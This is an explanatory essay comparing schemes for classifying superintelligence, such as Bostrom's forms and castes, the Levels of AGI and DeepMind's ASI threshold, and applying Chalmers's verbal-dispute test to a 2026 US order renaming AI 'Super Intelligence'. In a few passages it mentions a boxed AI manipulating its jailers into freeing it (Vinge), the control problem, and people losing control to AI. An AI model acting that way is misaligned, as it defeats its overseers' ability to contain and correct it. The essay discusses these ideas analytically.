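# Types of Superintelligence: Real Distinctions or Choices of Words?

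## The main schemes and the terms they use

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Later writers often quote this definition, including Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. The word usually refers to artificial intelligence (AI), although in principle it also covers enhanced humans and networks of people.

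Many of these writers then divide superintelligence into types, such as "speed" and "quality" superintelligences, "oracles" and "sovereigns", "hive minds", and "Level 5" systems. Their lists differ because some sort by how a system outdoes people, some by how far it outdoes them, some by whether it is one system or a population of systems, and some by what its operators allow it to do. These criteria are separate, so a single case can be classified by all four. For example, a population of AI agents could run at great speed, outperform every human expert, and do nothing except answer questions.

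The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and groups them by the form of the system, the technical path that leads to it, its effects on society, and the dangerous capabilities it might have. Superintelligence, AGI, and most of the types below belong to the group about form.

### Intelligence, AGI and superintelligence

Authors in this field use "intelligence" to mean competence, or how well a system performs on tasks that call for thinking. Whether the system is conscious is a separate question, which Bostrom's earlier essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* leaves open. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy writes in *The Universe of Minds* (2014), a survey of kinds of minds, that intelligence makes sense only in relation to some set of problems.

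The most formal version is the Legg-Hutter score, which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter devised. It is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is a task, meaning an environment and a rule for rewarding behaviour in it. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect from the task. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the task, so a task that needs one more bit counts half as much. Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use it loosely in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter. The score gives them grounds for treating intelligence as a continuum, and they see no need to mark precise thresholds along it.

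Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues use the median human as the standard. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models are already superhuman in many respects but lack generality. Superintelligence also requires generality. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are not superintelligences because each outperforms people in only one domain.

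Decades earlier, the statistician I. J. Good had called such a machine "ultraintelligent". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, which would leave human intelligence far behind. His definition specifies only a level of ability, so a machine could meet it by thinking faster than the cleverest person or by thinking better.

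### In what way the system is better

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, separated those two cases in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He was arguing that people could not keep a superhuman machine safely locked up. He compared the machine to a person confined at home by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he wrote, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

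Vinge called this fast-thinking form "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. He admitted that he could not describe it precisely, but illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which might never arrive at a human insight even if it ran very fast. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak form, but that the strong form was the better guide to what would come afterwards.

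The third chapter of Bostrom's book describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage in which an emulation at ten thousand times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. (Four hours at that speed contain 40,000 hours of thinking, or about four and a half years without a break.) At a million times human speed, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem almost still to such a mind, and in Bostrom's example it watches a dropped teacup drift towards the carpet for hours.

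A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 5*, one of her notes for an online reading group on the book, gives companies, governments and academic fields as examples of collective intelligences that fall short of this. A collective improves when it gains members or is better organised, and it does best on work that can be split into parts and done in parallel. In his earlier essay, Bostrom argued that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and they do many things worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The 2014 definition allows a superintelligence to be made of many minds, provided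 that it far outperforms every collective that exists now.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Bostrom compares the difference to the gap between humans and other animals, and to the gap between people with and without a particular cognitive ability. In Grace's summary, such a system can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, but it need not be better or faster at the things humans can already do. Trazzi and Yampolskiy point out that an AI on hardware no faster than a brain could still qualify. They write that a machine with permanent access to an offline copy of Wikipedia, which would fit in ten gigabytes of storage, would be qualitatively superintelligent in that sense.

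The forms differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach, the tasks a system can do itself. He expects them to have the same indirect reach, the tasks a system can do by first building other systems, because each form could eventually produce the others.

Grace remarked that the chapter seems to be about the ways intelligence can be better, more than about "forms" in general. She compared this to baking, where a better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. Collective intelligence seemed to her not to fit with the others, since it looks like a means of becoming faster or of doing better things. She noted that forms in general would also differ in many other ways, such as whether a system is an emulated brain or a synthetic design, whether it pursues goals or merely reacts, and whether it is nice or nasty.

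### How much better it is

Level schemes rank systems by height. The best known is "Levels of AGI", which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. Its main dimensions are performance, or how well a system does a task, and generality, or how wide a range of tasks it covers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, set out the thresholds. Above an "Emerging" level come these four:

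- Level 2, "Competent": the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Level 3, "Expert": the 90th percentile
- Level 4, "Virtuoso": the 99th percentile
- Level 5, "Superhuman": better than all humans

Morris and colleagues require a general system to meet the threshold across most tasks, but a narrow system only in its own domain. AlphaGo therefore counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", while they put the general-purpose models of around 2024 no higher than "Emerging AGI". They grade autonomy on a separate axis. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that this axis concerns how people and the system interact, and that a system's place on it does not change its level.

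Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five levels of generality, objecting that Morris and colleagues had allowed only two, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, Morris and colleagues look for the minimum performance that a system reaches across tasks, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel look at how many tasks it has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

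Genewein and colleagues use a shorter sequence of three points on the Legg-Hutter continuum. The first is AGI, at the level of the median human. The second is ASI, their abbreviation for artificial general superintelligence. They compare ASI with the top of the Morris scale but set a higher standard, since an ASI must outperform large groups of human experts, rather than individuals, on virtually all tasks. They give rough figures for the size of the group and the time it has to work. A system that matches but does not exceed expert level across a broad set of tasks would fall between AGI and ASI. They think it would arguably be a kind of superintelligence too, but they don't name it.

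Their sequence ends with Universal AI, the theoretical limit of superintelligence. Hutter's formal model of it is an ideal agent called AIXI, which by definition achieves the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. AIXI is incomputable, so no real machine can run it exactly, and ever more powerful ASIs can only approach it. Because AIXI is a learning procedure, the fair comparison is with a language model's architecture and training method rather than the trained model that people use.

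J. Storrs Hall's scale, which Yampolskiy reproduces in his survey, runs from "hypohuman" (below human capacity) to "hyperhuman" (much more powerful than a human). In between, it includes minds that do not fit a simple ranking, such as the "allohuman" mind, which is as capable as a human but in different areas. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical conditions for each of five levels, from scripted office automation to "Full AGI".

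### One system or many

Bostrom's collective form involves a claim about organisation, and other writers base their types on organisation. In 1993 Vinge listed several routes to superhuman intelligence besides a single computer that becomes "awake", including a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users.

Yampolskiy's survey contains finer divisions. The technology writer Kevin Kelly distinguishes a "global mind", a large mind whose component brains are below some critical threshold, from a "hive mind", whose smaller parts are each above it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel uses "mindplex" for a set of collaborating units that are each minds themselves. He also sorts minds by the number of bodies they control, which separates one mind with many robots from many minds with one robot each. The Institute for Law & AI's review includes a related term, "comprehensive AI services",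 for general capability spread over many separate services instead of one general agent.

Genewein and colleagues choose not to separate individual from collective superintelligence. In their usage, a single ASI may be a collective of millions of instances that act in the world in parallel. They set the threshold for ASI above the abilities of large groups of experts, partly to avoid having to say where an individual ends and a collective begins. They do, however, describe different ways that societies of such systems might be organised. In one, many near-identical copies share what they learn and cooperate closely. In another, varied specialists and generalists organise themselves through something like a market.

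### What the system may do

Bostrom's tenth chapter divides advanced AI into four roles, which he calls castes. *Superintelligence 15*, another of Grace's reading-group notes, summarises them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range. A tool differs from the other three mainly in having no goals of its own.

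None of the roles requires superintelligence. A pocket calculator is a narrow oracle with superhuman arithmetic, and an AI that works in an office under its own direction would be a sovereign. Bostrom describes the line between genies and sovereigns as a fine one. He also says that an AI in any of these roles could more or less imitate the others, so the roles do not differ in ultimate capability. He treats them as different approaches to the control problem, which is how to make sure that a very capable AI does what people want.

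Grace suggested that the castes reflect two underlying axes, goal-directedness and oversight. Goal-directedness is how much a system acts on a set of preferences rather than following rules or reacting to stimuli. Oversight is how much continuing say people have in what it does. She acknowledged that the castes do not fit the axes neatly, since tools belong in two places. Most tools have a person directing them all the time, but she could also imagine an "autonomous tool", such as a program that keeps reading scientific papers and writing accurate popular books without aiming at any particular outcome.

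More recent work treats permission as a matter of degree. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role while the agent works. In this scheme, autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from decisions about capability. To show this, the paper describes one agent at different levels of autonomy, with the same model, tools, operating environment and user request at each level.

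### The schemes side by side

Bostrom's collective superintelligence falls under two of the four questions because it specifies both how a system is better and how it is organised.

| Scheme | Question | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | How much better? | Far surpasses the cleverest individual in all intellectual activities |
| Vinge: weak and strong superhumanity | In what way better? | A human-equivalent mind at higher speed, or something more than that |
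| Bostrom: speed, collective and quality forms | In what way better? (collective: also one or many?) | Faster thought, many intellects working jointly, or thought that is smarter in kind |
| Morris and colleagues: Levels of AGI | How much better? | Percentile of skilled adults, for narrow or general systems |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: levels of generality | How much better, in breadth? | Number and variety of tasks mastered |
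| Genewein and colleagues: AGI, ASI, Universal AI | How much better? | Median human, large groups of experts, highest possible Legg-Hutter score |
| Hall: hypohuman to hyperhuman | How much better? | Capacity relative to a human's |
| Kelly: global mind and hive mind | One or many? | Whether each part is above a critical threshold |
| Goertzel: mindplex | One or many? | Whether each collaborating unit is itself a mind |
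| Bostrom: oracle, genie, sovereign, tool | What may it do? | Answers only, one command at a time, independent action, or no goals of its own |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | What may it do? | The user's role while the agent works |

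## How to tell a real distinction from a choice of words

Two people can use different schemes from the table above, give the same system different names, and still agree about everything it can do. For example, Genewein and colleagues would count a population of millions of cooperating AI instances as one ASI, while someone who follows Goertzel might call it a mindplex. If the two sides disagree about nothing else, the distinction is verbal, and it disappears once they say what they mean without the disputed word. A distinction is substantive if it marks a difference in the world that would remain even if everyone changed their words.

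### Banning the disputed word

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, describes a way to check whether a disagreement is only about words. He begins with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so as to keep the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it requires getting behind it. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

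Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises entirely because the parties disagree about what some expression in the sentence means. His test is the "method of elimination". First, the parties stop using the disputed word. Then they look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the world. Otherwise, it was probably verbal.

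People discussing a murder case can still disagree about whether the defendant stabbed the victim, even if they may not use the word "murderer". In the argument over whether Pluto is a planet, it is much harder to find a disagreement that remains without the word "planet", because astronomers on both sides can agree about Pluto's size, its orbit and the other objects near it.

Chalmers offers a shortcut for arguments of the form "What is X?", which he calls the "subscript gambit". Suppose one philosopher says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to ultimately originate one's choices. The gambit is to call the first ability freedom₁ and the second freedom₂. The two philosophers may still disagree about one of these abilities, for instance over whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂. If they don't, they were arguing about the word "freedom".

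The method also applies to AI. Two engineers might disagree about whether a company's ten thousand AI agents amount to a superintelligence. If they stop using that word, they may find that one predicts the agents could design a working vaccine in a month and the other doubts it. That disagreement is real, and a trial could settle it. Or they may agree on every such prediction and differ only because one of them reserves the word for a single mind.

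So the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a substantive dispute between another. Many disputes are partly verbal and partly substantive. Chalmers also points out that agreement can be merely verbal. Two forecasters may agree that superintelligence is five years away, although one means a machine that beats any individual expert and the other means a machine that beats whole institutions.

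Chalmers argues that once people agree about the properties of two things, the only open questions are how a community uses the word and how it should use it. On this view, there is no further question about which of the two is *really* superintelligence. He recommends starting from the roles we want a thing to play, such as explaining some behaviour, and then asking what can play them.

The exceptions are cases where the banned word expresses a concept so basic that the language has no other way to state the disagreement. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, its speakers could not express their moral disagreements without it, but those disagreements would still be real. Chalmers calls this "vocabulary exhaustion" and thinks it is rare. "Superintelligence" is an unlikely case, since nearly everyone who uses the word can define it in other terms.

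A verbal dispute can also be important. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, observes that the right response to a merely verbal dispute would seem to be declaring it over. But a court has to decide what "murder" covers before it can apply the law, and Chalmers notes that words like "torture" and "terrorism" have political force whatever philosophers say about their meanings. He reserves "mere verbal dispute" for cases where nothing important depends on the word.

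### Kinds as clusters of properties

The method of elimination shows whether people disagree, but a category can pass this test and still be useless, because almost any two systems differ in some way that one can describe without naming a type. For example, a system running on servers in Ohio differs from one running on servers in Oregon, but we don't need to call them different types of superintelligence.

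The philosopher Richard Boyd gave an account of what better categories have in common, using biological species as his main examples. Tigers share many properties, but none is essential, so a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. On Boyd's account, tigers form a kind because their properties tend to occur together and because one or more common causes keep them together. For a species, these causes include interbreeding and shared descent. Boyd called such kinds "homeostatic property clusters", by analogy with the processes that keep a body's temperature steady.

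The common cause makes the category useful for prediction. A zoologist who sees only a tiger's skull can infer a good deal about how the animal ate, moved and reproduced. The category of things that weigh more than a tonne has a sharp boundary, but we can infer almost nothing else about something from knowing that it belongs. Species support far more inferences, even though their boundaries are often blurred, for example where two species interbreed. A blurred boundary is therefore poor evidence that a distinction is only a choice of words.

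Boyd counts similar things as a kind only if their similarities have a common cause. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that AI is a "family resemblance" concept, Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for a concept whose examples have overlapping similarities but no single feature in common. Sinha also recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called intelligence a "suitcase word" because people pack many separate mental processes into it, such as perception, planning and self-awareness. If Minsky was right, a machine might gain some of these abilities without the others. "Quality superintelligence" or "Level 5" would be a kind in Boyd's sense only if something about such systems, perhaps their architecture or training, caused their other properties to occur together too.

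Boyd's account still leaves some room for choice. The philosopher Carl Craver has argued that people's interests help determine where one mechanism ends and the next begins, and so which clusters they count as a single kind.

### Why a convention need not be arbitrary

Rudolf Carnap, a leading figure in the Vienna Circle of philosophers, gave choice a larger place. He held that many key disputes in philosophy were verbal, and Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, thinks that more of them are substantive than Carnap did. But Carnap did not conclude that one definition is as good as another. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he described "explication", the replacement of a vague concept with a more exact one. He set four requirements for the new concept:

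- It should be similar enough to the old one to take its place in most contexts.
- It should have exact rules of use.
- It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that people can state many general laws with it.
- It should be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

An explication is a proposal, so it is more or less satisfactory rather than true or false.

One of Carnap's examples was "fish", which zoologists had replaced with a narrower concept that excludes whales. Chalmers also discusses whales. In *Moby-Dick*, the narrator Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, while accepting the naturalist Linnaeus's observation that it has lungs and warm blood. Ishmael and Linnaeus need not disagree about any fact of anatomy, so by the method of elimination their dispute is verbal. Yet zoologists had a good reason to exclude whales, because a class without them supports more generalisations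 about breathing, blood and reproduction than a class of all finned sea animals.

People can choose a definition, but what they can do with it depends on the world. A convention is arbitrary only where the alternatives would serve equally well, as with driving on the left or on the right. Often only part of a convention is arbitrary. Morris and colleagues could have set their "Expert" level at the 89th percentile of skilled adults instead of the 90th, and little would have changed. If they had compared systems with pocket calculators instead of people, their scale would have measured something different. An established convention also has an advantage over an equally good new one, because switching makes older documents harder to find and read.

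### Four tests

For any two proposed types of superintelligence, these ideas suggest four questions.

The first test is whether one property can vary without the other. If two properties always rose and fell together, their two names might well describe one thing. Autonomy can vary without capability, as the example in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* illustrated. The test can mislead in both directions. As far as anyone knows, the animals with hearts are the same as the animals with kidneys, an example the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous, but having a heart and having kidneys are different properties. People can also often imagine two properties separately when no one could build a system that has only one of them.

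One type of superintelligence can substitute for another if it can do the same work with similar amounts of time, money and hardware. This test follows Chalmers's advice to look at roles. If two types can substitute for each other, a user has little reason to care which one is at work. The test depends almost entirely on the limit on resources. Without that limit, nearly all types would count as equivalent, since even a person with a pencil, unlimited paper and unlimited time could carry out any calculation that a supercomputer can. Bostrom's claim that his three forms have the same indirect reach sets no such limit, because it concerns what each form could eventually build. Two things can also do the same work and differ in other ways that matter. A gas heater and an electric heater may warm a room equally well for the same price, but only the gas heater can fill it with carbon monoxide.

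Boyd's account suggests testing whether a type helps predict anything beyond its own definition. An operator who learns that a system is a speed superintelligence learns only that it is fast, which is true by definition. A more useful label would also help the operator predict the system's mistakes or decide how to supervise it. But a label may predict well only because it is correlated with something else. An AI model's release year, for example, is a good guide to its abilities, but those abilities come from the training methods and computing power available that year. A model made with an old method on new hardware would not fit the pattern. Nobody has a large sample of superintelligences either, so predictions about the types have to rest on theory or on weaker systems.

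The last question is whether anyone would act differently on learning the type. Chalmers similarly asks what depends on a suspect dispute. But a name alone can also change how people act. In one of his examples, a prize pays out only if the man goes round the squirrel. The answer then matters to whoever stands to win, although they could settle it just by finding out how people use the phrase "goes round". A question can also be substantive when no decision depends on it, as in Chalmers's example of whether the first $10^{100}$ digits of pi contain an odd or an even number of odd digits.

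The decision test therefore measures whether a distinction is useful, while the other three tests help determine whether it is real. If two types always occur together, can easily replace each other and support no separate predictions, the difference between them is very probably just a choice of words, even if many people base decisions on it.

### The "Super Intelligence" order

A dispute in American politics in late 2026 tests all of these methods. In September President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" in "artificial intelligence" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "superior intelligence" and "super intelligence", and that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence". On September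 29 he signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents (Stanciuc, 2026).

The new name was already in use for something else, and Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, called it an existing term of art. But the order gives it the meaning that US law already gives to artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people by making predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". Under that definition, a spam filter and a program that recommends films both count as Super Intelligence. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order changes federal terminology without changing which technologies federal law covers.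 Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless someone amends them.

Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the White House's reasons for the new name. According to the order, today's technologies go far beyond what people had in mind when "artificial intelligence" came into use, and do more than imitate or automate separate parts of human intelligence. The White House says the new name "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. Stanciuc adds, from the accompanying fact sheet, that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking.

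The next day, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a contrary order for state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", whatever "rebranded or different terminology" the federal government adopts. His reason, Carrasco (2026) reports in *Gavin Newsom desafía a Trump*, was that a new name neither reduces the technology's risks nor improves its regulation. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, objected on other grounds in early December. Giella quotes him predicting that Congress will use "SI" only for advanced language models that meet, or nearly meet, "the high bar of super intelligence".

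Chalmers's subscripts clear up most of this disagreement. Let superintelligence₁ be anything that meets the statutory definition of AI, and superintelligence₂ anything that meets Bostrom's definition. Trump, Newsom and Lieu can all agree that superintelligence₁ exists and that federal agencies use a great deal of it. If one of them says that the government's chatbots are superintelligent and another denies it, but they mean different things by the word, that part of their disagreement is only about words. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. That is a fair complaint about superintelligence₂, but it can't be true of superintelligence₁, because that term is defined to include ordinary AI.

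The word "artificial" causes a second verbal dispute because it can mean "made by people" or "fake". Today's systems are made by people, whatever they are called. Trump's complaint concerns the second meaning, but nobody in the quarrel was claiming that the systems are fake.

The official distinction between SI and AI is a choice of words by all four tests. The two terms share a definition, so neither can vary without the other. They refer to the same systems, so each can do the other's work without extra resources. A reader who learns that a program is SI can predict nothing more about it than if it were called AI. The distinction affects decisions only because the order requires civil servants to change their documents.

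The changes on government websites fit this reading. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) tracked official pages. On October 2, AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By October 29 it had become SI.gov and did not use "AI" at all. The new site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes the Genesis Mission, a science programme from November 2025, ten months before the order, as an "SI-for-Science initiative".

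Other parts of the dispute remain even without the two names. One is the White House's claim that current systems far exceed what people once imagined. The computer scientist John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, and Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines appeared only ten years later, so the claim is at least too simple. But it is about history and what machines can do, so evidence can count for or against it.

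Newsom's claim that a new name doesn't reduce any risk is also a claim about the world, and he is very likely right. But the White House's reasons concern how well the name describes the technology, so someone could accept both positions. Whether the change causes practical problems is a factual question too. The Wiley alert warns of possible trouble if federal terms diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, likewise sees a terminology problem for the people who run AI governance programmes. According to Giella, officials had mostly complied by December, but both terms still appeared on several departments' websites. The State Department called an international agreement its main effort on "Super Intelligence" on one page, but went back to "AI" further down the same page.

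Lieu's objection concerns which convention to adopt. Some philosophers call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which people seem to be describing a thing but are arguing for a particular use of a word. Carnap's requirements give reasons to prefer Lieu's usage. It keeps two words for two concepts, whereas the order leaves the stronger concept without a name. It also stays closer to what researchers already mean. The order is more exact, because it refers to a definition in law, while Lieu did not specify his threshold.

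The choice matters because legislators have begun to use the word. In September, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on one plan to prohibit superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence₂ would, if it worked, stop a small number of very advanced projects, while a ban that used the order's definition would cover spam filters.

In the executive order, Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to send him draft legislation that would define Super Intelligence in law, including any changes to the existing definition of AI. No draft appears to have become public by December 6, when Giella was still giving the order's borrowed definition as the official meaning. If Congress passes a definition with different boundaries and applies it to existing laws, the official distinction between SI and AI would no longer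 be only verbal, because those laws could cover some systems for the first time and stop covering others.

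## Better than whom, at what and by how much

Bostrom defines superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest", but he doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, by what margin or in how much time. If Congress ever bans superintelligence in his sense, it will have to specify these, because changing any one of them can change whether the same machine qualifies. For example, a program that translates between two hundred languages handles more languages than any individual translator. A large translation agency could match that range, but it would need days for a document that the program finishes in seconds.

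### Whether firms and states already count

The baseline is the person, group or organisation that a system must outperform to count as superhuman. Bostrom uses humans as the baseline for most systems, but he counts a group as a collective superintelligence only if it far outperforms every existing cognitive system, including companies and governments.

One participant in the 2014 online discussion of *Superintelligence 5* found it strange that "superintelligence" should mean one level of ability for a machine and a higher level for a group, because a word used that way can hardly play an interesting part in an argument. On the face of it, anyone who expects something special to happen when an AI reaches a certain level should expect the same when an organisation does. If organisations passed that level long ago and nothing special followed, that is some evidence against the expectation.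 The standard for groups also moves, because organisations keep improving.

Another participant replied that humanity as a whole is clearly superintelligent compared with any one person, and that Walmart and South Korea are more general and more effective than any living individual. In this participant's view, Bostrom leaves them out because he is concerned with a system outside humanity that could outperform everyone together and gain an unbeatable lead, and Walmart is not about to gain such a lead over its rivals or improve itself explosively. The participant conceded that Bostrom's definitions are rough, and that superintelligence is hard to define in a way that excludes governments, corporations and humanity itself.

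The first participant then pointed out that the usual arguments for an intelligence explosion do not depend on the system being software. Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines might apply just as well to firms that are good at organising firms. Anyone who expects an explosion from AI but not from firms needs a reason, although the participant thought reasons would not be hard to find.

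Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital systems that suggest some plausible differences between an AI and a company. Operators can copy an AI with everything it has learned, run it on faster hardware, and pool the experience of many copies. A company can't do any of this with its best engineer. Grace adds, in notes for the discussion, that organisations are slow compared with their members. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react at once, but any thinking that Target itself did about theft happened months or years earlier. Walmart and an equally capable AI would therefore differ in how fast they could grow, even if they could do the same things today. Giving groups a separate baseline does not express this substantive difference.

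Bostrom doesn't need a separate baseline to exclude companies either. According to AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense. A single firm can design an entire smartphone or run thousands of coffee shops at once, but no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second per move. The article adds that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, though Einstein succeeded.

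A company could try to hire Einstein, and Genewein and colleagues allow for this by defining a human collective's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, whether through its best individual or through a team of the ideal size. A group therefore never does worse than its best member, but at fast chess and many other quick tasks it does no better either. So even an ideally run company greatly exceeds individuals in many domains, but not in virtually all of them.

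This answer depends on how one counts domains. Someone who lists only big projects, such as designing aircraft or running a supply chain, will find that firms beat individuals in almost every domain. Everyone in the dispute over whether Walmart is superintelligent agrees about what it can do, so their disagreement is mostly about how to use the word.

### Which tasks count

The choice of tasks can reverse the verdict on machines too. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) considered what would follow from taking Legg's definition of intelligence literally and averaging performance over all possible problems. He imagined one agent that combined the separate AI programs of 2020 and so could translate between hundreds of languages, win most games and generate art. He concluded that this agent would outperform any person on average, though perhaps not humanity taken as a single agent. But most possible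 problems interest no one. Genewein and colleagues mention that the set could be restricted to tasks of current and future human interest. That restriction would make Yampolskiy's result much harder to reach.

Tests made for people have the opposite bias. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who observed that intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can perform, since including others would be pointless. A machine therefore gets no credit on such a test for abilities that people lack altogether. One of Yampolskiy's examples is predicting a person's age, sex and smoking status from a photograph of the retina, which software can do.

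"Virtually all" also leaves room for some failures. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that errors on particular tasks do not by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, just as an excellent IQ score does not show that it has broad abilities. So failing a child's puzzle does not prove that a chatbot isn't superintelligent. But a usable threshold has to specify how many failures it allows, and perhaps which ones, because a system that beat people at 99 tasks out of 100 would be far less useful if the remaining task was noticing its own mistakes.

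### The DeepMind threshold

Genewein and colleagues give an unusually specific threshold for ASI. The system must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts on virtually all tasks, and in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". The experts spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and accumulated knowledge available in 2010. Genewein and colleagues compare such a group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation.

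With 20,000 experts, the human side does

$$20{,}000 \text{ experts} \times 10 \text{ years} = 200{,}000 \text{ expert-years}$$

of work, where an expert-year is one expert working for one year. That is about 5,000 careers of forty years each. An ASI has to produce something better in one year, which works out at almost 550 expert-years every day. "Tens of thousands" could also mean 80,000, and then all of these figures would be four times as large. The threshold is therefore an order of magnitude, and the authors offer it only to give their informal definition some flavour.

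Some tasks take longer than the time limit however clever the system is. A participant in the 2014 reading group noted that a superintelligent drug developer would still have to wait years to learn how a drug affects people. If the human experts' plan includes a ten-year trial, the system can't complete the same trial in one year. It might avoid the trial, for instance with a better model of the body. Otherwise, such tasks must be among the exceptions that "virtually all" allows.

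The comparison uses experts from 2010 because tools and education make people more capable. Experts in 2026 can use AI models, so comparing each new AI with them would mean comparing it with people who already have the previous one. In the extreme case, people could match ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues reject this as contrary to the spirit of the term. They also argue that their hypothetical experts could not do this, because ten years from 2010 would not be enough time to build an ASI. Actual progress supports this claim, since by 2020 the world's AI researchers had produced the language model GPT-3 and the protein predictor AlphaFold, neither of which was anywhere near ASI.

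Researchers who measure progress need a standard fixed at one date. But the participant who defended Bostrom in 2014 said the comparison that matters to him is with the people alive when a system is built. An AI in 2100 that was superintelligent by 2014 standards but stupid by 2100 standards would not threaten to take over the world. A government worried about control should therefore compare AI with the people and tools it would face, including other AIs.

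Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, "human obsolescence". A system would be an ASI if it performed virtually the same alone as it did with a large group of humans, because the humans had nothing to add. Chess is a small-scale example, since a grandmaster who overrules a top engine today will usually make its play worse. This definition would not need a date or a headcount. Genewein and colleagues set it aside partly because it could put the threshold much higher. If people with AI assistants could keep adding something to very powerful systems, a system far more capable than any research field would still not qualify.

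They also thought the name would mislead, because even if people could add nothing to an ASI's cognitive work, somebody would still have to use it to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile. Yampolskiy argues instead that a human partnered with a sufficiently advanced AI becomes a useless bottleneck, and that people will eventually lose control, at least implicitly. The two sides may agree that humans would contribute little to the work but disagree about who would decide what work to do.

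### Thresholds in hours and people

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a way to make the time limit and the size of the group adjustable. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. He uses experts because most people have hardly any experience of most tasks, so beating "most humans" at chess or programming means little. His examples run from quick reactions to long projects:

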